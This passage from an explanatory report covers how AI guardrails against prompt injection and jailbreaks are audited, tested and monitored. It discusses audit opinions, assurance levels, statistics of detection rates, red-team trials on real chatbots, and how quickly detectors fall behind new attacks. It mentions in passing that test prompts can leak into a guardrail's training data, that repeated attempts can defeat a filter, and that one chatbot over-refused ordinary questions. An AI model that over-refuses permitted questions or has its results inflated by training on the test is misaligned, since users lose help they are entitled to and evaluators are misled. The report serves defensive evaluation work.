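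Missing evidence can also lead to a qualified opinion if it affects only part of the claim. If a client's restrictions would clearly lead to a disclaimer, the auditor normally has to refuse the engagement at the start.

These opinions assess whether a claim is accurate, so using them to rank products can be misleading. A maker that claims its guardrail catches 40% of attacks should get an unmodified opinion if that is true. A competitor that claims 99% could get an adverse opinion even if its guardrail catches 93%. All else being equal, the bank should prefer the second guardrail, although it would have good reason to distrust the competitor's advertising.

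An opinion also has a date, and the auditor has no duty to do further checks after that date, even if the maker retrains the guardrail the following week. This makes an opinion closer to a test report than to a certificate with regular surveillance. The auditor must still respond to new information about the original conclusion, such as the discovery that the maker had trained the guardrail on the test prompts.

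### Confirming the maker's tests or running new ones

In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of advanced AI developers, published a report on third-party assessments. The Forum distinguishes between confirming a developer's work and testing the same claims in a different way, which it calls "robustness". Outsiders can also lend the developer expertise or extra staff for its own assessments. This may improve the assessments, but it doesn't provide an independent opinion on them.

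To confirm a claim, an assessor can rerun the developer's tests, review whether they measure what they should, or check the reasoning that leads from the results to the conclusion. Rerunning tests can reveal mistakes in the original scoring, or results that change with small differences in wording. To rerun them, the assessor needs nearly the same version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, which the Forum says is often difficult to get. Reviewing the tests' design takes fewer resources but can't reveal problems that appear only when someone runs them.

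In a robustness assessment, the assessor chooses the methods and may attack the system as a criminal would. The results depend heavily on the assessor's skill, so an unskilled team could easily conclude that a weak guardrail is strong.

Rerunning the maker's test and testing with new prompts catch different errors. Suppose the maker reports that its guardrail caught 96% of 2,000 attack prompts, and the auditor reruns the test and gets 95.8%. The maker evidently didn't invent the number. But if the prompts had leaked into the guardrail's training data, the rerun would repeat the inflated result. New prompts would be more likely to expose the problem, as the large drop in Young's study suggests.

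New tests are also hard to interpret by themselves. If the guardrail catches 80% of the auditor's 500 prompts, the maker may have exaggerated, or those prompts may have been harder than the maker's. An auditor who has also rerun the maker's test can rule out a scoring error and focus on how the two sets of prompts differ.

How much of this work the auditor needs to do depends on how the claim is worded. Rerunning the test might be enough to check a claim about those 2,000 prompts, but a claim about prompt injections in general would also require testing with new attacks.

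### How much the auditor gets to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which show how far readers can rely on an audit. The levels are for companies that build the most advanced models, and the paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company as well as its products. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC.

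| Level | Typical length | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system through its programming interface (API), with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | The auditor can find glaring problems but takes much of what the company says on trust |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the systems' internals, samples of logs and training data, internal documents, and staff in several departments | The auditor can detect carelessness and cherry-picked results but assumes the company isn't actively deceiving it |
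| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | The auditor can detect most concealment |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | The auditor can detect deliberate deception, even by a determined company with large resources |

The name of the first level comes from accountancy, but Brundage and colleagues relate "very high assurance" to the checks countries need for arms control agreements. In January 2026, they thought auditors could already work at level 1 and expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They didn't consider levels 3 and 4 feasible yet. Their rough cost estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

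A guardrail maker is much simpler to audit. The table below illustrates what the first two levels might require of it and isn't part of the proposal.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks | Four months |
| Product | API access to the current version and two earlier ones, with adjustable thresholds | Also the classifier's internals and the software that acts on its labels |
| Records | A written statement of how the maker trained and tested the guardrail | Also samples of the training data and test logs, reports of missed attacks, and records of who approved each release |
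| Staff | Interviews with a few key people | Interviews with engineers, product managers and customer support |
| Tests | The auditor's own attacks and harmless messages | Also a rerun of some of the maker's tests, and a check that customers receive the version the auditor examined |
| Possible conclusion | "In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the guardrail misses the claimed rates" | "We reproduced the maker's results and confirmed that it followed its own release checks for version 4.2" |

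Access to the training data could make the biggest difference. A level 1 auditor would have to accept the maker's written assurance that no test prompts had leaked into the data. A level 2 auditor could search part of the data for the prompts, but might still miss a leak in the rest.

Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but readers draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. A guardrail maker might sell an accurate version and a faster, cheaper one, and submit only the accurate one for audit. The opinion would be correct, but it would mislead a bank that bought the cheaper version. A level 2 auditor would be more likely to notice this because it would see more of the maker's products and records.

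A single guardrail should cost far less to audit than a frontier AI company. But even a tenth of the level 1 estimate would be $30,000 to $60,000, which is a lot for a two-person company that updates its product every month.

### A trial on two AI systems

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes an assurance process designed at Carnegie Mellon University and tried on two real AI systems. The accounting firm PwC helped fund the work.

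Kim and colleagues distinguish assurance from audit. An audit examines a system's results, usually after release, to find out what is wrong. Assurance also covers how people designed and built the system, continues throughout its development, and aims to help them improve it. They count an audit as one element of assurance. The IAASB instead treats helping a client improve as consulting, a separate service, although an auditor may add recommendations to a report if they are clearly separate from the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for work that includes much of what Kim and colleagues call assurance.

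The process has four components:

- a table of who should be responsible for what at each stage, from the decision to use AI to monitoring after release
- interview questions for each group, including managers, developers, users and the people the system affects
- a "maturity matrix" that grades both the process and the outcome of each stage, from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading"
- a template for the final report

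Data Science for Social Good hosts the template online as DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*. The assessor gives the system and each stage of its development one of four ratings. The lowest is "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation", which works like a disclaimer of opinion. The other three mean that the system falls short of basic expectations, meets them, or also follows best practice. For these, the assessor judges the system against the researchers' view of good practice, so the developer doesn't have to make a claim first. The opinion is based on "the information provided to us", so the developer can still influence it by choosing what to provide.

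The first trial involved a retired tool that had labelled business documents at a large private company. The researchers interviewed four employees and used what they learned to revise the process. They then interviewed seven people about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance also watched a ten-minute presentation of the process and gave their opinions.

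The interviews revealed problems that an accuracy test would have missed. Managers had pushed for the document tool because they wanted to show that the company was doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. Its developers hadn't consulted the intended users enough, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing agency's tool wanted to know how it affected people later on but had no way to find out.

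Most of the experts thought the process was comprehensive and that experienced assessors could learn it easily. One repeatedly called it too high-level, and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. Three warned that errors could arise, partly because assessors' judgments might be inconsistent. A lawyer at a car company couldn't imagine any organization they had worked with volunteering for the process.

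This is weak evidence for an opinion on a guardrail's performance, since Kim and colleagues didn't collect either system's data, performance records or documentation. They tried out the interviews but hardly tested the part of the process that judges outcomes. They also applied their own method without comparing it to another, and found the experts partly through their own contacts. They acknowledge these limits and call the evidence exploratory. Interviews could still be useful for a guardrail, for example by revealing that its developers never asked a bank what its customers write.

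### When the criteria are weak

An auditor can follow every rule and still produce a useless opinion if the criteria are poor. Two makers could each claim a 95% detection rate, one against crude attacks from a public list and the other against new attacks by skilled testers. Both could get unmodified opinions, and a buyer who compared only the percentages would think the products were equally good.

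The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they are relevant to users and come from the law or from recognized experts who followed an open process. Brown concedes that AI has few such criteria, so auditors mostly have to assess criteria developed for a single engagement. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* notes that auditors can find it hard to choose criteria without a comprehensive framework, and Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models* reports that the lack of a clear standard makes some auditors reluctant to do this work.

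Some existing material offers a starting point. Rödl & Partner's *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861* describes a 2023 German auditing standard that provides criteria for AI systems in general and leads to reports based on ISAE 3000. BDO's *Obtaining Assurance Regarding Your AI Processes* says that the accounting firm has already issued assurance reports on processes that involve AI. But a standard for all AI systems is unlikely to settle which attacks a guardrail should stop, and a report on a company's processes wouldn't settle it either.

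Supporters can fairly reply that laboratories and certifiers have the same problem, since a laboratory has to choose its attacks and a certifier needs both attacks and a pass mark. An auditor at least has to ask whether the choice was reasonable, and must not use criteria designed for one engagement if the resulting report would mislead its users. If only part of a claim has suitable criteria, the auditor can give an opinion on that part and explain that the opinion doesn't cover the rest.

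Buyers could also help choose the criteria. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users were involved in choosing them. A group of banks could agree on which kinds of attacks and harmless messages the test should include, and let each maker state its own rates. That should be easier than agreeing on a pass mark, because banks with different needs could use the same test.

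Legal liability may make audits less helpful. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) reports one commenter's view that, if auditors can be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. An auditor who fears a lawsuit would rather confirm that a guardrail blocked 1,900 of 2,000 listed prompts than say it suits a bank's chatbot. NTIA wants audits to cover both whether a system performs as claimed and whether it is fit for purpose where people use it. The bank would probably have to ask explicitly for an opinion on fitness for purpose, and pay more for it.

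### When judgment hides weak evidence

An opinion can also conceal how little evidence there is for a claim. The IAASB says auditors can't ordinarily express their level of assurance as a number, so one auditor may call a level "reasonable" that another would call "limited". This is a bigger problem for AI than for company accounts, because the same AI system can respond differently each time. Brown admits that auditors haven't settled how many outputs to examine, or how to treat random variation when deciding whether a claim is materially wrong.

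The main safeguard is the auditor's file, which must record the work, the evidence and the important judgments clearly enough for an experienced auditor unconnected with the job to understand them. Auditors must consider evidence that contradicts a claim as well as evidence that supports it, and record how they dealt with anything important that conflicts with their conclusion. This gives them a reason to be careful, but the bank normally can't read the file. It sees only the opinion and a summary of the work, which the auditor can write in very general terms.

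Publishing the test results with the opinion would be a better protection. The IAASB allows a report to include detailed findings if they are clearly separate from the conclusion, and an auditor can give a separate conclusion on each part of a claim. If the report gave a conclusion and results for each language, a good average couldn't hide a guardrail's failures in Polish. The auditor could withhold the test prompts so that attackers and the guardrail's makers couldn't study them.

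An auditor's opinion adds little to the test results unless the auditor understands the subject well enough to tell a good attack from a bad one. Brown observes that people who can test AI systems often lack training in assurance, and that trained auditors often lack the technical knowledge. An auditor may hire an outside expert to design the attacks, but must know enough about the field to assess that expert's work, and remains solely responsible for the opinion. The IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on using such experts for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Before relying on an opinion, the bank could ask who designed the attacks and what experience they had.

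## How far a test result supports a claim about use, and for how long

Publishing results, certifying a guardrail and giving an opinion on a maker's claim all depend on tests, and people disagree about how much a good test result justifies. Makers would like to conclude that a guardrail that blocked 98% of the attacks in a test is suitable for a bank's chatbot. Critics object that the test didn't include the bank's own attackers and customers, and that the guardrail may have changed since.

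In an invented example, a laboratory tests a guardrail on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless messages. The guardrail blocks 980 of the attacks and wrongly blocks 10 of the harmless messages, so its detection rate is 98%, its miss rate is 2% and its false positive rate is 1%. A bank is considering it for a chatbot that receives a million prompts a day.

### How precise the 98% is

If the laboratory had drawn a different 1,000 attacks from the same source, the guardrail might have blocked 972 of them, or 986. A 95% confidence interval expresses this chance variation as a range, here about 96.9% to 98.7%. If the laboratory repeated the test many times with fresh attacks and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true detection rate for attacks from that source.

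The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.1%, and more than twice as many attacks would get through at the high end as at the low end. A test with ten times as many attacks would make the interval only about three times narrower.

| Attacks in the test | Attacks blocked | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 96.9% to 98.7% |
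| 10,000 | 9,800 | 97.7% to 98.3% |

A guardrail can block every attack in a test and still have a miss rate above zero. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of blocking 300 attacks in a row, so a laboratory that finds no misses in 300 attacks can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 1%. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible miss rate after a perfect score is three divided by the number of attacks.

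Even specialists can miscalculate how many prompts a test needs. To have 99.99% confidence of seeing a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts. Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI, puts the number at about 10,000, which would give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure even once. His essay appears in the *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) from AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of Singapore's digital regulator. The correct number strengthens his argument that testers can't find rare failures by brute force.

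All these calculations assume that the attacks were drawn independently. Suppose the laboratory instead started with 50 tricks and made 20 versions of each, and the guardrail blocked either every version of a trick or none. Blocking 980 attacks would then mean blocking 49 of the 50 tricks, and the interval would widen to 89.5–99.6%.

### What the rates mean for a million prompts a day

In the laboratory's test, the guardrail blocked 990 messages, of which 980, or 99%, were attacks. But half the test messages were attacks, and a bank's customers rarely attack its chatbot. Suppose the chatbot receives a million messages a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are attacks. At the test's error rates, the guardrail would stop 980 attacks and miss 20. It would also block 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages, so only about 9% of its blocks would be correct.

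As with GuardionAI's guardrail, only the base rate has changed, meaning the share of prompts that are attacks.

| Share of prompts that are attacks | Attacks missed per day | Harmless prompts blocked per day | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1% | 200 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 9,999 | 1% |

Whether it is acceptable for only 9% of blocks to be correct depends on what happens after a block. If the chatbot just asks the customer to rephrase, about one harmless prompt in 100 causes a minor annoyance. If an employee spends two minutes on each blocked prompt, the bank needs more than 360 hours of staff time a day. For half of the blocks to be correct, the guardrail's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Raising the detection rate, even to 100%, would hardly help.

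The false positive rate also has an interval. Ten wrong blocks in 1,000 harmless messages are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which for this bank means between 5,400 and 18,300 harmless prompts wrongly blocked a day. If a laboratory tests many attacks but few harmless messages, the bank is left unsure about its false positive rate, the number that most of its customers would notice.

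The College of Policing's *Validation and verification*, guidance for British police forces on testing AI tools, warns against using accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are correct) for rare events. In the bank's example, the guardrail would judge 99.0% of the million prompts correctly, but a filter that blocked nothing would score 99.9%, because its only errors would be the 1,000 attacks. The College recommends using precision (the last column of the table above) and recall (the share of real cases that the tool catches) instead.

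### When an attacker can try again

If a tool has a 2% miss rate, an attacker has a 2% chance of getting through on one attempt, but a higher chance over repeated attempts. If each attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. The attacker's chance of getting through reaches 50% after about 35 attempts and 99% after 228.

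Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance that at least one succeeds could be higher or lower than 64%. Fifty rewordings of one trick may all fail if the guardrail detects the trick. An attacker who learns from each failure should have a higher chance of success.

How well the guardrail protects the bank also depends on the system around it. If the bank suspended an account after five blocked messages, the same attacker would have only about a 10% chance of success before losing access. Suspending accounts would work well for a chatbot that requires a login, but badly for one on a public web page, where the attacker could start a new session. The same guardrail, with the same test result, could therefore be good enough for one of the bank's chatbots and too weak for another.

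### Whether the test attacks resemble the real ones

The interval of 96.9% to 98.7% applies only to attacks like those in the test. If the bank faces different attacks, the true rate could lie far outside that interval. A bigger test of the same kind would narrow the interval but still wouldn't measure the rate for those different attacks.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compared 14 guardrail models on 79,331 samples from four public collections. With that many attacks, a 98% detection rate would be precise to about a tenth of a percentage point. But the samples cover eight kinds of harmful content, including violence, hate speech and health misinformation, so the bank can't tell from the results whether a guardrail stops investment advice or instructions hidden in a document.

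GuardBench, built by Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez, tests guardrail models more broadly by combining 40 datasets, with prompts in French, German, Italian and Spanish as well as English. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's four best Granite Guardian models scored 86% and 85% across the datasets. The only other companies with models in the top ten were Nvidia and Meta, whose models scored between 76% and 82%. IBM had trained its models only on English data, so the results are some evidence that they can work in languages they weren't trained on.

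A guardrail is less likely to do well by luck on a test that covers so many datasets, but its average score is weak evidence of how it will perform in any one use. A guardrail that scored 95% on 36 of the datasets and 5% on the other four would also average 86%, and those four might measure exactly what the bank needs. *PolyGuard* suggests that this unevenness is common. It tested 19 guardrail models on safety rules from eight fields, including finance and law, and found that many models' scores varied widely between categories of risk.

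An overall score also depends on which measures are averaged. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules), combined five measures into one score: two of protection against nine attacks, plus false positives, delay and memory use. Prompt-Guard came first overall, although one of the protection measures suggested gaps in its detection. GuardReasoner protected better but ranked lower because it was slower and less convenient. No guardrail was best at everything, and the paper concludes that the right choice depends on where the buyer will use it. Artificial Analysis, which built a guardrail benchmark with Nvidia, also wants buyers to consider misses, false positives, delay and cost together.

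Public tests may also be too easy. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) found that fairly simple classifiers matched or beat guardrails that cost much more to run, including on datasets the classifiers hadn't been trained on. One explanation it offers is that the public data already represent the variety of jailbreaks well, in which case buyers could save a lot of money by using simple classifiers. Another possibility is that public datasets resemble each other more than they resemble new attacks.

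Young's results support the second explanation. All the guardrail models he compared, not just Qwen3Guard, did worse on his 145 new prompts, and their ranking changed. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts | Harmless prompts let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
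| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

Young suggests that the last two models may be better choices for buyers who expect new attacks, because their scores fell least. One reason for doubt is that both models blocked more than a third of harmless prompts, as the last column shows. Nearly all the new prompts were attacks, so a model that blocks too much would do relatively well on them. At the bank, either model could block more than 300,000 harmless prompts a day. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B looks like a better compromise, since its score on new prompts is within the margin of error of the leaders' and it handles harmless prompts much better.

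The comparison has weaknesses. The public set mixed harmless prompts with attacks, although Young's other figures imply that Qwen3Guard still caught about 90% of the public attacks. Young wrote the new prompts himself and may have favoured tricks he expected to work. The sources he lists also add up to 100 more prompts than his stated total. These problems make the exact size of the drop uncertain, but they could hardly explain a drop of 57 points.

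None of these tests shows what happens when someone studies a particular guardrail to beat it. Bassani and Sanchez (2025) found in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* that a single adversarial token (a word or part of a word chosen to cause an error) succeeded against guardrail models 44.5% of the time on average.

A good score on a public test is little more than a reason to shortlist a guardrail. It doesn't show that the guardrail is fit for a bank's chatbot unless someone also shows that the test inputs resembled what the bank's customers and attackers would send.

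### Testing with the buyer's own messages

The simplest way to show that is to test the guardrail where the bank will use it. The College of Policing requires police forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data "regardless of how much testing it has undergone before". Its example is a tool trained on domestic abuse cases, which might work badly for female perpetrators or male victims because the training data contained few of them. A national test, or a test in a force with different records, could miss this problem.

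Under the guidance, a force begins with tests on data the tool hasn't seen. It then tries the tool with a few users in real conditions, without letting the outputs affect the public. The bank could similarly run the guardrail on a copy of its chatbot's traffic for a week, and staff could then read a random sample of the prompts it would have blocked. This would give the bank a good estimate of the false positives among its own customers, which no outside laboratory can provide without access to their messages.

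It would reveal much less about missed attacks, because real attacks are rare and nobody has labelled them. To find them, the bank would need testers to write attacks specifically for its chatbot.

Singapore has tried this kind of testing on a larger scale. In a pilot that began in February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the regulator IMDA, paired 17 organizations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each firm had to test a real application, not just the model inside it. The testers rarely used standard public datasets, except to check for harmful content in applications open to the public. Finding suitable test data was a major challenge in 13 of the 17 pairings, according to the AI Verify Foundation, and most testers had only a few hundred test cases. An application that passed all of 300 test cases could still have a failure rate of nearly 1%.

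One of the applications was AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions about Singapore's Changi Airport. It has one filter for incoming questions and another for outgoing answers. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes how two firms tested the chatbot in copies of the live system.

PRISM Eval, from Paris, sent the chatbot about 27,000 hostile prompts covering six kinds of harmful behaviour. Its software adapted the prompts to the chatbot's replies, and a language model graded each reply from −2, a complete refusal, to +4, detailed harmful information. A grade of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. Guardrails AI tested everyday use, with about 100 simulated conversations on each topic in the airport's documents. It measured invented facts, toxic language and over-refusal, meaning refusal of questions the chatbot had the information to answer.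 The automated graders had to be adjusted over three or four rounds before they agreed with the airport's criteria.

PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps needed to get a harmful answer. This measure suits a chatbot that anyone can attack repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the average would be 50. But the testers had no accepted figure for how high this average should be, so the airport had to interpret the result using its own expectations.

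The Changi tests were closer to real use than any public benchmark, but they had limits. The case study describes 100 conversations per topic as statistically robust, although a topic with no failures in 100 could still have a failure rate of about 3%. PRISM Eval had built its software mainly for testing language models and concluded that testing complete chatbots with filters requires more specific attacks. The testers also examined only the chatbot's final answers, so the results don't separate the effect of the filters from that of the model. The published case gives no failure rates because the organizers didn't ask to see the results.

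In another case from the pilot, the firm Verify AI tested an insurer's public road safety chatbot with 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 relevant questions that went beyond the chatbot's source document, and 50,000 attacks. The AI Verify Foundation reports that the chatbot often refused reasonable safety questions, and that many of its apparent errors were really refusals. If the testers had used only attacks, they would have counted the chatbot's caution as a success. They couldn't see its guardrails, which made it slow and difficult to work out why it failed.

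Verify AI spent 38 hours on the work and less than £1,000 on commercial language models, and the insurer spent about eight hours in meetings. Changi's test took longer: the airport and PRISM Eval each spent about 50 hours, and a developer spent roughly a week. These figures weaken the objection that only large organizations can afford to test a guardrail locally, although a small charity would still have to find and pay a competent tester.

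A permanent program, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed in July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Two participants, Fourtitude and Dynamo AI, worked together on a customer-service chatbot that had to handle sensitivities about religion, race, politics and royalty. AI Verify Foundation's *AI assurance reflections insights and readiness for 2026* reports that they concluded companies can't "copy-paste" guardrails from one setting to another.

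IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) turned lessons from the pilot into voluntary guidelines. It rejects a single pass mark for all applications and has each organization set its own thresholds before testing. It accepts public benchmarks if they are well designed and represent the organization's situation. This is a sensible compromise, because the bank can use a laboratory's results for attacks that every chatbot faces and spend its own money testing its chatbot's investment advice and how it handles customers' languages and the documents it retrieves.

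### How quickly a result goes out of date

Even a good local test shows only how a tool performed at the time of the test. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector's performance declines. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

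The detector did not change, so a report from the first month would still have listed the right version, but its results would have been badly misleading. If the bank faced 1,000 attacks a day, the number missed would have risen from 2 to 55. An attacker with 50 independent attempts would have gone from about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once to about 94%.

Piet and colleagues prevented most of this by retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retraining cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%. Such retraining works while attacks change gradually, but it can fail on a completely new kind of attack, which the detector may label as harmless and then learn to let through.

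The exact rates probably don't apply to guardrails today. The data come from an early period of jailbreaking, and the researchers used archived votes on a website where people shared attacks to estimate how some of them spread. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. A guardrail could become less effective faster if attackers are studying it.

These results create a dilemma for reviewers. The College of Policing tells police forces to lock a tool before testing it in real conditions, so that it doesn't change during the test. The test result stays valid for a locked guardrail, but the guardrail becomes less effective as attacks change. Weekly updates keep it useful, but the bank is soon running a version that nobody outside the company has tested.

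One solution is to test the maker's process for updating its guardrail as well as the current version. A laboratory could give the maker January's attacks and test the updated guardrail on February's, then repeat this for several months. The result would remain informative after the next update, as long as the maker kept using the same process. It wouldn't rule out a bad release, so each new version would still need a quick check.

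The system around the guardrail can also change. Suppose the guardrail misses 20 attacks a day and the chatbot's model refuses 15 of them, so five succeed. If the bank switches to a cheaper model that refuses only five, 15 succeed. The guardrail still detects the same share of attacks in incoming prompts, but the chatbot gives three times as many harmful answers. The new model may also phrase its answers differently, which could affect the guardrail's checks on outputs.

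Small configuration changes can also affect accuracy. Young tested five guardrail models with seven templates, the standard wording placed around each prompt the model classifies. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point. A buyer can't tell in advance whether a change that looks minor is safe for its product.

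### Reports, repeat checks and monitoring

A dated report is the cheapest option and can be very precise about one version. If it gives the version, settings and test dates, a buyer can see when it no longer applies, but nobody is required to check the tool again.

Periodic surveillance, which some certification schemes require, catches gradual decline. If the miss rate in Piet and colleagues' study had risen steadily, it would have increased by about 1.8 percentage points every three months, enough for a quarterly test of 1,000 attacks to detect. But a maker that updates its guardrail weekly would release about 13 versions between quarterly tests, and a bad version could run for weeks before anyone noticed.

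Continuous monitoring seems to solve the problem of test results going out of date, and official guidance generally favours it. Singapore's IMDA calls monitoring after release essential. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from CDDO, the British government's digital office, says that testing is ongoing and covers systems already in use.

For a guardrail, though, monitoring reveals false positives much better than missed attacks. If an update raises the false positive rate from 1% to 1.5%, the bank's daily blocks jump from about 11,000 to about 16,000, and staff can see the problem the next morning. If an update instead lowers the detection rate from 98% to 90%, five times as many attacks get through, but daily blocks fall by only 80. Nobody would notice that drop, because random variation alone would typically move the total by about 100 a day.

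Reading the prompts that the guardrail let through wouldn't help much, because only 20 of them are missed attacks and about 989,000 are harmless. An employee who read a random 1,000 of them every day would find one missed attack about every seven weeks.

The bank can address this by planting attacks whose correct verdict it already knows. If it sent 100 of them a day through the guardrail, keeping them apart from real accounts, it would have 3,000 results after a month, enough to estimate a detection rate of 98% to within about half a percentage point. The estimate would cover only the kinds of attack the bank had planted, so the bank would need to add new kinds regularly. Continuous monitoring therefore works best as a supplement to outside tests.

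### What should trigger a retest

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for British government departments, advises teams to retest a model after any change, including new data, a new release or changes to the surrounding software. It also recommends matching the amount of testing to the possible harm. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which issues the AIUC-1 certificate, argues that a bank approving a high-risk use of AI should record which changes would require a new assessment.

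Requiring a full retest after every change would be unworkable for products that change weekly, so the table gives a proposed rule for the bank's guardrail that is more selective.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The maker retrains or replaces the classifier | A short check before release, with attacks and harmless messages, and a full test if the results get worse |
| Someone changes a threshold, blocking rule or template | Both error rates for the messages that the change affects |
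| The bank replaces the chatbot's model | The guardrail's checks on outputs, and the whole chatbot under attack |
| The bank adds a language or a new source of documents | New attacks and harmless messages of that kind |
| The chatbot gains a power, such as moving money | A full test, with a new decision on how many misses the bank can accept |
| A new kind of attack appears, or an attack succeeds | That attack and variations on it, within days |
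| Blocks or complaints rise suddenly | A sample of recent blocks, then whatever the sample suggests |
| Nothing known has changed for three months | A full test with new attacks |

The last row allows for changes among attackers that the bank hasn't noticed. Three months is a judgment. At the average pace in Piet and colleagues' study, a guardrail's initial 2% miss rate would nearly double in that time. For a chatbot that only explains opening hours, a year would probably be soon enough.

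Retests also have to be large enough. If the guardrail blocked 980 of 1,000 attacks in March and 970 of a new 1,000 in June, its miss rate would appear to have risen by half, but the difference could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 2% to 3%, the laboratory would need about 3,800 attacks in each round. It would need fewer if it sent the same attacks to both versions, because it could look at the verdicts that changed. It is best to use new attacks as well, since the maker may have trained the new version on the old ones.

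The test equipment can change as well. PRISM Eval upgraded its platform in the middle of the Changi test, and the team had to rewrite its scripts to finish. If a laboratory changes its attack software or automated grader between rounds, it should also run the new setup on the old version of the guardrail. Otherwise it can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the product or the test.

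Most of these triggers work only if the bank learns of the change. A company that runs a guardrail on its own servers can replace the classifier without the customer noticing. The bank should ask for a contract that requires notice of each new version and lets it keep the old one for a few weeks while it tests the new one. The laboratory can also print an expiry condition next to the result, such as "Version 4.2, default settings, tested in March. This result expires at the end of June, or earlier if the classifier changes."

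## Who pays the reviewers, who checks them and what they may publish

Even a recent, well-designed test is of little use if the reviewer had a reason to make the product look good. The laboratory could truthfully call itself a third party even if the maker of the bank's guardrail had chosen it and paid its fee.

People disagree about whether a reviewer is independent enough if it depends on a company for money, access or permission to publish. Audit firms tend to argue that professional rules and disclosure keep paid reviewers honest. Critics think such a reviewer will eventually soften its findings, and they want someone other than the company to choose and pay it.

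### What each way of paying rewards

| Source of the money | Example | What it may tempt the reviewer to do |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | F5 hiring SecureIQLab to test its AI firewall | Give lenient or cheap reviews so that makers come back |
| The laboratory, which then sells marketing rights | SecureIQLab's comparison of AI firewalls | Design tests in which many products do well |
| A pooled fund | Pollution audits in a trial in Gujarat, India | Do as little work as the fixed fee allows |
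| Public money | The UK's AI Security Institute | Avoid findings that embarrass the government |
| Donations | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models | Avoid upsetting the companies that give it access |

Credit ratings offer some evidence on the first arrangement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. We would expect this pattern if fees influenced ratings, but such a comparison can't rule out other explanations.

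A company may pay its reviewer even though it would prefer another source of funding. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would work inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a wider interest in customers believing that the models are safe.

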